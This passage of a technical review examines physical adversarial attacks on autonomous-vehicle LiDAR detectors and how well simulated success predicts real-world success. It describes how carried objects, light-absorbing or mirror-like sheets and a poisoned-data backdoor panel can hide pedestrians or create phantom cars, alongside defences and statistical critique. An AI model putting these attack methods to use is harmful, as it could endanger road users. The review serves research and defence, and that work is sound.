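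The difference matters because the RS-Ruby's beams are very unevenly spaced. According to RoboSense's *The Key Challenges and Solution of LiDAR For High-Level Autonomous Driving*, more than 100 of them lie 0.1 degrees apart, in a band from 6.39 degrees below the horizontal to 3.81 degrees above it. The rest cover the other 30 degrees of the 40-degree field of view. With the sensor 1.8 m above the ground, the dense band reaches the ground only beyond 16 m, so a closer pedestrian's legs get far fewer beams than the upper body.

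The RS-Ruby would put about 50 lines on a 1.75 m tall pedestrian at 20 m, compared with 12 or 13 from the Velodyne used to record KITTI. According to RoboSense's data sheet, the RS-Ruby still puts about 12 or 13 lines on the same pedestrian at 80 m. Doubling the beams from 64 to 128 can therefore quadruple the lines on the target.

If the researchers kept every second beam, their 64-beam scans had a spacing of 0.2 degrees in the central band, half the Velodyne's nominal 0.4. Keeping every fourth beam would give 32 beams spaced 0.4 degrees apart. A separate 32-beam sensor from the same manufacturer would have a similar spacing, because RoboSense describes the RS-Ruby's resolution as three times that of its RS-LiDAR-32.

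On either reading, the 32-beam field test has the line spacing closest to that of the KITTI-like sensor in CARLA. PointRCNN's result in that test was 94.3%, compared with 94.6% in the simulation.

These results don't establish that CARLA was accurate to within a third of a point. A detector trained further on 128-beam scans may miss more pedestrians of every kind when three quarters of the beams are gone, which would raise the rate for a reason unrelated to the carried objects. The jump is also oddly sudden for PointRCNN, whose rate rose by 0.6 points from 128 to 64 beams and by 9.1 from 64 to 32.

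### PointRCNN against the other five

The headline comparison, 94.6% in CARLA against 84.6% on the field, therefore mixes several changes:

| | CARLA | Test field |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | KITTI configuration, simulated | RS-Ruby, 128 beams |
| Target | generated 3D person with object | real person holding real objects |
| Scenes | three CARLA maps | one type of outdoor site |
| Further training | for the digital scenes | about 5,000 real frames |

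Nobody can say how much each change in the table contributed to the ten points, and some of the changes probably worked in opposite directions. The denser sensor should help the detector, while the real objects could help either the detector or the attack.

In CARLA, the full search averaged 87.7% over all six detectors. If that average includes the 94.6% for PointRCNN, the other five averaged 86.3%, compared with 86.9% on the field under standard conditions. In that case, almost the entire drop from CARLA to the field was in PointRCNN, the one detector against which the researchers had optimised the prompts.

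The attack may work partly by covering the body with something large and partly through finer details suited to how PointRCNN responds to simulated points. The covering would work against any detector, even with a participant's unsteady grip, while the effect of the finer details would disappear on the field and bring PointRCNN down to the level of the others. Cheng and colleagues' plain sphere fits this explanation, since it matched most of the optimised shapes in CARLA. The explanation remains a guess because the search optimised against only one detector. Repeating the search against PDV would test it. If the explanation is right, PDV's rate should then be the one that drops between CARLA and the field.

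## Surface material and position as the means of attack

The carried objects in OBJVanish, like most of the earlier designs, work by putting a solid shape in the path of the laser beams. Other attacks depend much less on shape and instead use a surface that reflects light away from the sensor, a surface of unusual brightness, or an ordinary object in a carefully chosen place. These objects are so simple that fabrication errors can hardly weaken the attack. But a simulation can predict their effect only if it models the returning light correctly, and CARLA's intensity formula includes neither material nor angle.

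### A hole that looks like a car

*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto et al., 2025) presents Shadow Hack, an attack that makes a detector report a car that does not exist. A flat sheet on the road returns almost no laser light and leaves a hole in the point cloud. Real cars leave similar holes because they block the beams that would otherwise reach the road behind them. The danger is that the vehicle brakes for the nonexistent car.

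Detectors seem to learn this mistake from KITTI's labels. The dataset's annotators drew boxes even around cars completely hidden from the LiDAR. Of the 28,242 car boxes Kobayashi and colleagues examined, 332 contain no points, and 2,820 (one in ten) contain ten or fewer.

The researchers modelled the hole as a trapezoid with three dimensions. They fixed its length after preliminary tests and searched over the other two, giving each candidate the score

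$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[C(d_i)>\tau\right]$$

Here C(d_i) is PointPillars' confidence in the false car at distance d_i, and τ is a threshold. The score counts the distances, between 7 and 17 m, at which the detector reports a car. The search needs no gradient, and Kobayashi and colleagues estimate in their replication instructions that it takes 30 minutes of computing. Two shapes tied for the best score, although one had about 1.7 times the area of the other, so the design has no fine detail that fabrication could lose.

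### One cloth, several sensors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how many points three kinds of surface removed, compared with bare asphalt, at distances of up to 14 m. A mirror-like sheet removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of the points on average across the five sensors they tried. A film that filters infrared light gave less consistent results.

A cloth that absorbs infrared removed 99.5% of the points from a Velodyne VLP-16, but it removed less than 10% from three other sensors at most distances. The researchers suggest that the VLP-16 has weaker pulses or a less sensitive receiver. The beams also struck the cloth at a shallow angle, and the cloth seems to absorb less light at such angles.

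To simulate such a cloth, a simulator would therefore need the sensor's wavelength, the angle of each beam and the weakest return the receiver can register, as well as a table of reflectivities. A model calibrated on the VLP-16 would predict no returns from the cloth, which would be badly wrong for the other three sensors.

### The ideal sheet and the real one

The researchers ran the simulated test in AWSIM with a virtual 64-line Ouster OS1-64 sensor and gave the sheet an ideal surface that produced no returns. PointPillars detected the false car continuously from 11 to 21 m, with similar ranges in four other scenes. SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND, detected it from 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN never detected it. The researchers attribute this to PointRCNN's reliance on points it has already classed as part of an object, which a hole does not contain.

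Then they laid a real mirror-like sheet on a road and recorded 50 scans with an OS1-64 at each of five distances. The table compares how often the detectors reported a car on the sheet:

| Distance | PointPillars, simulated | PointPillars, real | SECOND-IoU, simulated | SECOND-IoU, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% | outside the range | 0% |
| 10 m | edge of the range | 100% | about 100% | 98% |
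| 15 m | about 100% | 98% | about 100% | 0% |
| 20 m | about 100% | 0% | about 100% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% | outside the range | 0% |

The physical experiments confirm that the attack can work on a real sensor. But of the five combinations of detector and distance in this table with a simulated success rate of nearly 100%, the physical rate stayed high for only two and fell to 12% or less for the other three. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the physical experiments as validating the simulated ones.

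Kobayashi and colleagues blame real-world noise, to which they consider SECOND-IoU more sensitive. The geometry of the beams suggests why a little noise could matter so much. On a flat road, neighbouring scan lines are about

$$\Delta d\approx\theta\,\frac{d^2+h^2}{h}$$

apart, where θ is the angle between two beams, h is the height of the sensor and d is the distance. If the OS1-64's beams are evenly spaced, the gap is 0.7 m at 10 m, 1.6 m at 15 m and 2.9 m at 20 m. At the longer distances, the whole attack consists of two or three missing lines, and a few stray returns from an uneven sheet could break the pattern.

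The surrounding road also becomes harder to detect with distance. By the simple formula for received power, a road surface returns about an eighth as much light at 20 m as at 10 m, because the distance doubles and the beam strikes at a shallower angle. If some of those returns drop out, the hole no longer has a clear outline. Nobody had measured the sheet beyond 14 m, so the assumption of a perfect hole was least certain at the distances where the simulation failed.

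Each set of 50 scans is close to a single trial. Moving the sensor by half a metre would have shifted the scan lines and might have changed a result from 0% to 100%, or the reverse. A slow drive towards the sheet would have tested the predicted range much better than five stops did.

### When the labels change

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two datasets whose annotators label only objects with at least some LiDAR points. The attack failed against both. To separate the effect of the labels from differences in sensors and streets, the researchers changed KITTI's labels to follow a rule like that of nuScenes and retrained the detector. The attack became much less effective.

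This is convincing evidence that the labels cause most of the weakness. It also means that a simulation with a perfect model of the sheet could still predict the physical result incorrectly if its detector and the vehicle's were trained on different data.

The researchers' defence, BBValidator, raises the bottom of each box slightly to leave out the road, then discards any box that contains too few points. With suitable settings, it removed the false car from all 111 attacked scans, and average precision on KITTI hardly changed. However, BBValidator might also discard the box around a real car if an attacker covered the car in a material that returns little light, because that box would also contain few points.

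Adding a camera did not prevent the false detections in the simulated test. As the vehicle approached from 30 m, PointPillars detected the false car in 33 of 80 frames, and the camera detector in none. The fusion rule accepted an object if either sensor found it, so it accepted all 33 errors. Under this rule, an attack that adds an object has to deceive only one sensor, while MSF-ADV has to deceive both.

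### Mirrors that return the wrong points

A mirror can produce a false point instead of a hole in the point cloud. If a mirror-like sheet lies on the road 15 m ahead and a lorry stands 10 m beyond it, a beam from a roof-mounted sensor can reflect off the sheet and hit the lorry about 1.15 m above the ground. The light returns by the same route, and the sensor records a point about 1.15 m below the road. An ideal surface that returns nothing, as in the AWSIM test, is therefore a fair model only if the reflected beam has nothing to hit.

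*Seeing is Deceiving*, the mirror study that tested a real car running Autoware, also used CARLA, but did not ask CARLA to compute the reflections. The researchers first recorded real false points with a 128-line Ouster sensor. They then fitted formulas that predict when the points appear, where they appear and how many there are. The one for the number of points is

$$N=c\,A^{1.25}\cos^{3.5}\theta\;\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

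where A is the mirror's area, θ its tilt and d its distance from the sensor. The constants μ and σ set the distance at which the effect peaks and how quickly it fades on either side. In CARLA, a program evaluates the formulas for each scan and decides at random whether the false object appears. If it does, the program scatters N points around the predicted position and adds them to CARLA's own scan.

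This is a sensible workaround for a simulator that cannot trace reflections, but it builds the agreement between the real and simulated points into the test. CARLA contributes only the traffic and the car's reaction. The method also shares some faults with cruder ones, since the added points form a round cloud instead of lying on the laser rays, and the program keeps the original points behind them, as Tu and colleagues' shortcut did.

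The paper's formula does not quite reproduce the paper's simulations. For three arrangements, the simulations gave about 200, 55 and 25 false points, whereas the formula with the paper's coefficients gives about 140, 85 and 3. One possible reason is that μ should vary with the mirror's tilt, but the table of coefficients lists a single value for it.

In CARLA, the car braked for the false object in all three arrangements, and the vehicle behind hit it. The real car, driving itself at 8 km/h, also stopped. Autoware classed the false object as a vehicle with 65% confidence for a medium-sized mirror array and 74% for the largest. The collision occurred only in CARLA, where the result also depends on how quickly the simulated driver behind reacts.

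### A backdoor with a reflection model

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2026) uses reflected brightness directly. It describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker alters the training data so that the detector learns a hidden response to a trigger, in this case a small flat panel on the back of a car. The detector behaves normally until the panel appears, then shrinks the car's bounding box or drops it. The attack requires access to the training data.

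To put the panel into KITTI's scans, the researchers had to give its points realistic intensities. They started from the Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of how rough, matt surfaces scatter light:

$$R=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A+B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\varphi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ is the surface's diffuse reflectivity.
- A and B depend only on its roughness.
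- α and β are the larger and smaller of the angles at which light arrives and leaves, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface.
- Δφ is the difference between the two directions around that perpendicular.

KITTI's scans do not record these angles, so Chaturvedi and colleagues averaged over them. The term with Δφ averages to 1/π and the product of sine and tangent to 4/3, which leaves a constant:

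$$R\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

The constant is a good approximation for a LiDAR, although the averaging does not suit one very well. The laser and the receiver sit side by side, so light arrives and leaves in almost the same direction, Δφ is zero and α equals β. With the roughness the researchers give for their preferred surface, and allowing for a tilted panel catching less light, the relative brightness is 0.70 face-on, 0.70 at 30 degrees and 0.64 at 60 degrees. A perfectly matt surface without roughness would lose half its brightness by 60 degrees.

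Chaturvedi and colleagues model distance by reducing the number of points on the panel as the car gets farther away, but they do not reduce the intensity of each point.

### What the reflection model added

For the physical test, the researchers put real panels on a vehicle and recorded about 500 pairs of LiDAR scans and camera images. The table gives the success rate of the box-shrinking attack on these recordings, with the complete method and with each part removed:

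| Detector | Complete method | Without the reflection model | Without the distance scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| SECOND | 94.0% | 57.1% | 79.6% |
| PointPillars | 90.2% | 53.1% | 85.7% |
| MVX-Net (LiDAR and camera) | 95.9% | 81.6% | 79.6% |

The reflection model added 37 percentage points against SECOND and PointPillars, far more than the 10 to 15% given in the paper's text. It added 10 and 14 points against the other two detectors.

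The main results probably rest on about 49 scans, not 500. An extended version of *MOBA* (2025) gives success rates of 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% from three viewing directions. These fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which add up to 46 of 49, or the 93.9% in the table for VoxelNet. Many of the other rates are also multiples of 1/49. With so few scans, a gain of 37 points is still clear, but a gain of 10 points is less certain because it amounts to about five scans.

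The multiples also suggest that each rate is the share of scans in which the attack worked. The paper defines the rate for this attack as the proportion by which the box shrinks, but that measure would rarely produce such multiples.

Another comparison makes the physics look less important. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the simulated panel random intensities, the physical success rate against MVX-Net was 91.8%, or about two fewer successful scans than with the reflection model. A fixed intensity of 0.5 gave 79.6%. Perhaps the main benefit came from presenting the panel to the detector at many brightness levels during training. That would help designers, because random variation is much easier to add to a simulator than measured reflectivities.

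The material of the real panel mattered more. Against MVX-Net, the attack succeeded in 95.9% of cases with a bright matt surface, 78.4% and 37.3% with two polished metals, and 46% to 51% with printed paper. The researchers had scored the materials in advance with a formula that combined matt and mirror-like reflection. The formula correctly predicted that the bright matt surface would work best, but it misranked the others. It put one of the metals second and paper last, whereas in the physical test that metal came last, behind paper.

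MOBA shows that changing the simulated intensity can greatly change the physical result. This effect may be weaker for an object built to fool an unaltered detector, which has never learned to treat the object's brightness as a signal. MOBA does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because Chaturvedi and colleagues used KITTI only for training and report no matching success rate for simulated panels.

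### Ordinary objects in computed places

*LiDAttack* (2024) describes a 2021 attack by Zhu and colleagues that works with objects of almost any shape. The attacker computes where in the scene extra points would disturb the detector, then puts any objects with reflective surfaces around those places. According to Guesmi and Shafique, the method ranks the candidate places by their effect on the system's output and succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Seeing is Deceiving* lists the simulated test as run on a dataset, not in a driving simulator, and the physical test as an outdoor perception test with drones.

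Because the attack uses drones, it must tolerate placement error. A drone hovering in a breeze drifts, and at 15 m a drift of 20 cm up or down moves the object by about two lines of a 64-laser sensor. About three lines would still hit an object 30 cm tall, so it would keep supplying points, but at different heights from the computed ones. The attack can work despite this drift only if the detector responds in much the same way to points anywhere in a region at least as large as the drift. *LiDAttack* says that the objects go "around" the computed locations, which implies some tolerance but does not specify how much.

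Shadow Hack measures a different kind of placement error, though only in simulation. When the vehicle was 1.5 m to either side of the sheet's lane position, the false car still appeared at least 90% of the time over roughly the same distances. When the sensor was raised by 30 cm, the range where the attack always succeeded shifted to 15 to 22 m. Errors of this size would ruin a design that needed particular beams to hit particular facets. A large hole changes little when the vehicle moves sideways, but a higher sensor spreads the scan lines differently along the road.

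### Hiding landmarks

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, attacked localisation, the part of the driving system that works out where the vehicle is. A common method, called registration, finds matching points in two scans and computes the movement that lines them up:

$$\min_{R,\,t}\sum_i w_i\,\big\|R\,p_i+t-q_i\big\|^2$$

Here p_i and q_i are matched points, w_i is the confidence in each match, and R and t are the rotation and shift between the scans. The attack uses infrared-absorbing cloth to cover the objects that provide the highest-confidence matches, so the program has to rely on worse matches.

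Lao and colleagues first deleted the corresponding regions from KITTI scans. In the harshest setting, the average position error of GeoTransformer, the most accurate of three registration networks, rose from 0.07 to 0.68 m. In Autoware, which uses a different registration method, deleting six regions at a crossroads produced errors of 0.28 m and then 0.5 m, until satellite positioning brought the vehicle back on course. The physical test used a vehicle-mounted VLP-16 LiDAR, and hiding one region raised GeoTransformer's error for a selected pair of scans from 0.13 to 5.95 m.

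Hiding trusted landmarks made localisation worse in each of these settings, and the paper calls the effect "highly consistent", but the size of the error varied. GeoTransformer was the hardest of the three networks to disturb on KITTI, yet a single cloth caused an error of 5.95 m, almost nine times the network's average error in the harshest KITTI setting. That figure is one example rather than an average, because the researchers chose a pair of scans that looked vulnerable and compared two separate drives.

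Lao and colleagues also conclude that the attack works across types of LiDAR, because they tested it on data from 64-, 128- and 16-line sensors. Only the 16-line sensor, a VLP-16, scanned a real cloth. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the same model barely detected an absorbing cloth that other sensors recorded well. The two cloths may differ, and Lao and colleagues hung theirs upright instead of laying it on the road, but the physical result could still depend heavily on the choice of sensor.

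Attacks on detectors will probably not show the same agreement between simulated and physical results. The localisation attack only removes points, so a simulation can imitate it by deleting them, provided that the real cloth absorbs the light. Most attacks on detectors also need to add points in the right places. Registration can fail when it loses a few good matches anywhere in the scene, and if the route is built by aligning pairs of scans, one failure shifts every later position. A detector, by contrast, judges a car mainly from the points on and around it and processes each scan separately.

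If the cloth hides a signpost from a registration network, a detector trained on KITTI might falsely detect a car in the gap behind the cloth.

### Using intensity to catch an attack

*Seeing is Deceiving* outlines a defence called light fingerprinting. A neural network would examine the intensity, calibrated reflectivity and pulse width of each return and estimate what kind of surface produced it. The researchers have not built it, and they note that training would require large datasets labelled by surface material.

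The idea could be a serious problem for objects designed by shape alone. From the point cloud, a defender knows the distance d of a surface and can estimate its tilt α. The simple power formula then gives its reflectivity, up to a constant that depends on the sensor:

$$\rho\propto\frac{I\,d^2}{\cos\alpha}$$

where I is the measured strength of the return, before any correction for distance. A car seen from behind combines paint, glass, rubber and a very bright number plate. A printed mesh usually has one reflectivity all over. Tu and colleagues' optimiser never considered this difference, and Cheng and colleagues' tests removed it by setting every intensity to zero. An object could fool a detector that ignores intensity and still stand out clearly in a separate check. The attacker could respond by matching the surface to a car's, but would then need the reflection model that most of these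 designs leave out.

Ordinary roof boxes and furniture would also look unlike a car, so this kind of check cannot simply reject unfamiliar materials. It would be safer to keep the suspicious points as an obstacle of unknown type and have the vehicle slow down for it.

Intensity is less useful against the other attacks. A hole has no returns to examine, so the defender has to notice missing points instead. False points from a mirror may look normal, although the researchers expect the return to be detectably "too perfect". The light behind a false object has also scattered off an ordinary wall or car. The reported distance equals the real length of the light's path, so a mirror that reflects 98% of the light and is larger than the beam would weaken the return by only about 4% over its two bounces.

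A detector that takes intensity as an input also gives an attacker another signal to manipulate, as in MOBA. A separate check on the detector's output would avoid this, as long as the check's own training data were clean.

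## How well simulated success predicts physical success

Several of the attacks described so far worked both in simulation and against a real sensor. They show that a solid object can deceive a LiDAR detector, but not how well a simulated score predicts physical success. If the score is predictive, objects that score high in simulation should work better on the road than objects that score low. The published trials can't show this, because most of them tested very few objects, all of which had already scored well in simulation.

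### The cases side by side

| Study | Simulated test | Real sensor | Built and tried | Physical control | What counts as success | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv | object rendered into a real scan | HDL-64E | one printed object, 36 frames | box, missed in 6 of 18 frames | Apollo misses the object | 91–96% | 100% |
| MSF-ADV, cone | cone rendered into KITTI scans and photographs | VLP-16 and a phone camera | one miniature cone, 20 positions | ordinary cone, found at 19 of 20 positions | camera and LiDAR both miss the cone | 100% | 90% |
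| MSF-ADV, cube | no matching figure | HDL-64E | one printed cube, 108 frames | box, found in 84 of 99 frames | Apollo misses the cube | – | 99% |
| AE-Morpher | SVL, 64 lasers | RS-LiDAR-16 | cardboard, two slow approaches | plain cardboard, at night only | the detector misses the car | 88–98% | 71% and 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues | KITTI-CARLA | not named | one printed object on a small car | none | relative loss of precision | 29–68% | no figure |
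| OBJVanish | CARLA | RS-Ruby, 128 lasers | everyday objects carried by a person, ten poses | none | PointRCNN returns no box, or one with an IoU below 0.1 | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| Shadow Hack | AWSIM, simulated OS1-64 | OS1-64 | one mirror-like sheet, 50 scans at each of five distances | bare asphalt, for lost points only | PointPillars reports a false car | about 100% at 15 m and 20 m | 98% at 15 m, 0% at 20 m |

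The table omits the study by Tu and colleagues because they do not report building their rooftop object. It omits MOBA because that paper gives no matching simulated rate. It also omits the mirror study that used CARLA, because that study fitted its simulated points to real measurements.

The percentages in the last column don't rank the attacks, because the studies count success differently.

### Which figures belong together

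Shadow Hack has the best-matched pair. The simulated and the real sensor were the same model, and the detectors and distances were the same too. It also has the largest disagreement. If a success rate above 50% counts as "worked", its results for PointPillars and SECOND-IoU give nine clear combinations of detector and distance:

| | Real sheet worked | Real sheet failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sheet worked | 2 | 3 |
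| Simulated sheet failed | 0 | 4 |

A tenth combination, PointPillars at 10 m, lay at the edge of the simulated range, and there the real sheet worked in every scan.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests and separates two kinds of error. A simulator gives false confidence if the real system fails a test that it passed in simulation, and a false alarm if the failure occurs only in simulation. By these definitions, Shadow Hack's simulation produced three false alarms and, at 10 m, came close to producing false confidence. False confidence is the more serious error because it leaves a dangerous fault in the car, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time. A single accuracy figure that combines them would hide how often the more serious error occurs.

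In the other pairs, the simulated and physical tests match less closely. LiDAR-Adv used the same detector and definition of success in both settings, but its simulated rates cover new positions up to a metre from the original ones, and its physical rate covers a short stretch of road. MSF-ADV's simulated cones stood 7 m away, while the miniature represented a cone at about half that distance. OBJVanish changed the sensor, the person and the scenes between CARLA and the field. AE-Morpher's pair is the weakest because it changed the number of lasers and where the object was mounted.

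Taken at face value, the changes from simulation to reality range from a gain of nine percentage points (LiDAR-Adv) to a loss of about 100 (Shadow Hack at 20 m). Their average would not be meaningful, and the table doesn't provide a factor for correcting a new object's simulated score.

### What a test of prediction would need

Predictive validity is the degree to which simulated scores forecast physical scores across many objects. To measure it, a laboratory would need both scores for the same objects, and the objects would have to come from the whole range of simulated scores. In practice that means five things:

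1. Generate a large set of designs and keep the bad ones.
2. Choose perhaps 20 of them, spread evenly from the lowest simulated score to the highest, and add plain objects of matching sizes.
3. Simulate each one with the sensor, distances and mounting that the physical trial will use.
4. Build them all, including those that the simulation expects to fail.
5. Drive towards each one many times, in random order, with the detector and the definition of success fixed beforehand.

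Suppose object i has a simulated success rate $s_i$ and a physical rate $r_i$. The simplest measure is the mean difference:

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-r_i)$$

It shows whether the simulation flatters the attack in general. But a simulator could overstate every object by 20 points and still put them all in the right order, which would be enough for choosing between designs. Another could have a mean difference of zero and rank the objects at random. So the order needs its own measure, and the usual one is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it is

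$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between object i's rank in simulation and its rank on the road. A value of 1 means the same order, and a value near 0 means no relationship.

Rank correlation treats all reversals of the same size alike, even though swapping two objects with physical rates of 70% and 72% does little harm. *SimFoundry* (2026), a robotics paper on building simulated scenes, also reports the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. In the notation used here,

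$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big]$$

This metric looks at pairs of objects that simulation ranks in the wrong order and measures each mistake by the gap in physical success between the two objects. It takes the largest mistake involving each object, then averages over all objects. A score of zero is perfect.

The last measure is the share of objects that work physically among those that worked in simulation. It is the easiest measure to understand and to misread. If 80% of all objects work on the road regardless of their simulated score, then 80% of the simulated successes will work too. Simulated success predicts physical success only if this share is higher than the share among objects that failed in simulation.

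Each of these measures should also use the effect that remains after subtracting that of a plain object of the same size. Large objects hide more of a car than small ones, both in simulation and on the road, so raw scores could correlate well merely because size affects both, even if the optimised details had no physical effect. Cheng and colleagues' spheres in CARLA are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

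None of the studies in the table made such a test. AE-Morpher had enough designs for one (400), but it dropped every design that failed the first digital check and ran its large comparison in a simulator. Matched comparisons are common elsewhere in driving research, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found direct or matched comparisons in 132 of their 235 studies. They still call for new benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that publish the full table of agreements and disagreements, and that separate routine cases from those near the pass mark, where a small error changes the verdict. For example, an object that hides a car in 95% of frames can remain dangerous if that rate falls by ten percentage points, but the same drop would make an object harmless if it had hidden the car only just long enough for the tracker to lose it.

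### Nine navigation programs in a scanned room

In robotics, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether the better of two navigation programs in a simulator is also the better one on a real robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned it in 3D, and loaded the scan into the simulator Habitat. Nine programs then drove the same routes in the real room and in its copy, with the same starting points and directions. With three layouts, five routes and three repeats, each program made 45 runs in each setting. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

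With the settings from a 2019 competition run in the simulator, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, so the simulated scores could not predict which programs would do badly in reality. The same problem arises when adversarial objects are selected for near-perfect simulated scores.

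Kadian and colleagues found a major cause. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping, and the programs had learned to use this as a shortcut. Switching the sliding off raised the correlation for success to 0.844. They also scored the programs by success weighted by path length, which gives less credit for detours. For that score, their published averages allow all the measures above to be worked out:

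| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Mean simulated score minus mean real score | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Linear (Pearson) correlation | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation | about 0.70 | about 0.90 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| MMRV | 0.11 | about 0.04 |

Changing one setting improved every measure, although the simulation then slightly underestimated physical success instead of overestimating it. In another test, deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned room lowered the correlation by 23%. CARLA's simplified car meshes may therefore make tests of finely shaped objects less predictive of physical results.

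Kadian and colleagues chose the setting by trying 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise on the same nine programs they used to report the result, so the improved correlation may be somewhat optimistic for new programs. With only nine programs, the estimate is also imprecise. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

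The sliding robots are a close parallel to an optimised mesh, because both come from a search that rewards whatever works in the simulator, even if it would fail physically. An optimiser in CARLA could rely on steep, dark facets that return points only because the simulator ignores angle and material. These errors don't average out, because the search selects for them.

Other robotics work suggests that simulated results predict physical ones much better when the simulation mirrors the physical experiment. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real robot results with a general benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, so models that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. With simulations designed to mirror the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895. KITTI-CARLA is closer to the general benchmark, because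 it copies KITTI's sensor but none of the streets or cars in any physical trial.

In the robotics studies above, each data point is a program. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) computes the same correlation using one data point per object, which pairs the object's simulated and real success rates. A LiDAR study would also need one data point per object, with a fixed detector in place of the robot's fixed test procedure.

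A high average success rate on the road would not make up for a low correlation between simulated and physical results. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) makes this point about robots, and it applies directly to adversarial LiDAR objects. If every printed object worked but the simulated scores were unrelated to how well each one worked, researchers could not use the simulation to compare attacks or to tell whether a defence that halves the simulated success rate helps on the road.

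### Thirty-six frames from one drive

Cao and colleagues reported no detections of their printed object in 36 frames. If the frames were independent, it would be easy to say how high the true detection rate p could still be. The chance of seeing no detections is $(1-p)^{36}$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/36}\approx 0.08$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 8%, which would be an impressive result. But frames from one drive are not independent. A common rough correction replaces the number of frames n by an effective number

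$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

where c is the correlation between two frames of the same drive. The bound then rises quickly:

| Correlation between frames | Effective number of frames | Upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Nobody has published the correlation for this test, so the correct row of the table is unknown. Shadow Hack's sensor was parked, so its 50 scans at a given distance all had the same geometry and probably belong near the bottom.

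Extra frames from the same drive add little information when the frames are highly correlated, so it is more useful to run more drives. If 29 separate drives produced no detection at all, the upper bound on the share of drives with a detection would be just under 10%, however correlated the frames within each drive were.

A few drives can be enough to show that the adversarial object is harder to detect than a plain box. Suppose a team drives past each three times, in random order, and the detector misses the object every time and finds the box every time. If the two were equally hard to detect, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. With five drives past each, it would occur one time in 252. Five extra drives cost little compared with printing the object, hiring a car and closing a road, so the lack of repeats is one of the more avoidable weaknesses in these trials.

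MSF-ADV's miniature cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 random positions, or 90%, compared with 100% in simulation. Twenty trials are too few to give more than a very rough estimate of this apparent drop. Even if the positions count as fully independent, the true physical rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

MSF-ADV simulated one scene 100 times, but repeating a simulation has a limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that tests with the same modelling error are not independent evidence, however many there are.

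### The best of twenty designs

Researchers usually build the design with the best simulated score, and this choice alone can create a gap between simulated and physical results.

Imagine 20 objects that would all hide a car 60% of the time on the road. The simulator is right on average, but its score for each object is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some objects get lucky scores, and the highest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The best simulated score therefore averages

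$$60+1.87\times 10\approx 79$$

Suppose a team builds the object that scored best in simulation, at 79%, and measures about 60% in physical tests. Selecting the best score can produce this 19-point gap even if the simulator has no bias. The best score would average 72% with five candidates and 85% with 100, so a more thorough search produces a larger apparent gap. The ten-point drop in OBJVanish for PointRCNN, the detector used in its search, is well within the range that selection could produce, although nothing published shows how large the simulator's errors were.

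Real designs differ in quality, so a high score usually reflects some merit as well as luck. If the true rates also vary by 10 points around 60%, the best of 20 simulated scores averages about 86%, and the object with that score has a true rate of about 73%. Picking the top scorer therefore gains about 13 points over the average design, but the simulated score overstates that object's true rate by about another 13.

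Selecting designs by simulated score also makes the simulator look less predictive than it is. In this second example, the correlation between simulated and true rates is 0.71 across all designs. Among the top tenth by simulated score, it falls to about 0.38, because these designs have similar scores and luck accounts for more of the remaining differences. A laboratory that built only its ten best objects could easily conclude that the simulation was nearly useless for ranking designs, because it would not have tested the lower-scoring ones that would reveal the stronger correlation.

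Including poor designs also reduces the number of drives needed, because it widens the spread of true success rates. A physical rate based on ten independent drives has a standard error of about 15 points when the true rate is 60%. If the objects' true rates have a standard deviation of only 10 points, even a perfect simulator's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.54 with the measured rates. Forty drives per object would raise this to 0.79, but testing 20 objects would then take 800 drives. If the standard deviation is 30 points, ten drives per object give a correlation of about 0.9.

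Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction. A team that tries several prints or test sites and publishes only the one that worked will report a physical rate that is too high. The studies in the table do not list failed attempts, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. Publishing the object, the site and the number of drives before testing would remove this doubt.

### Newer detectors

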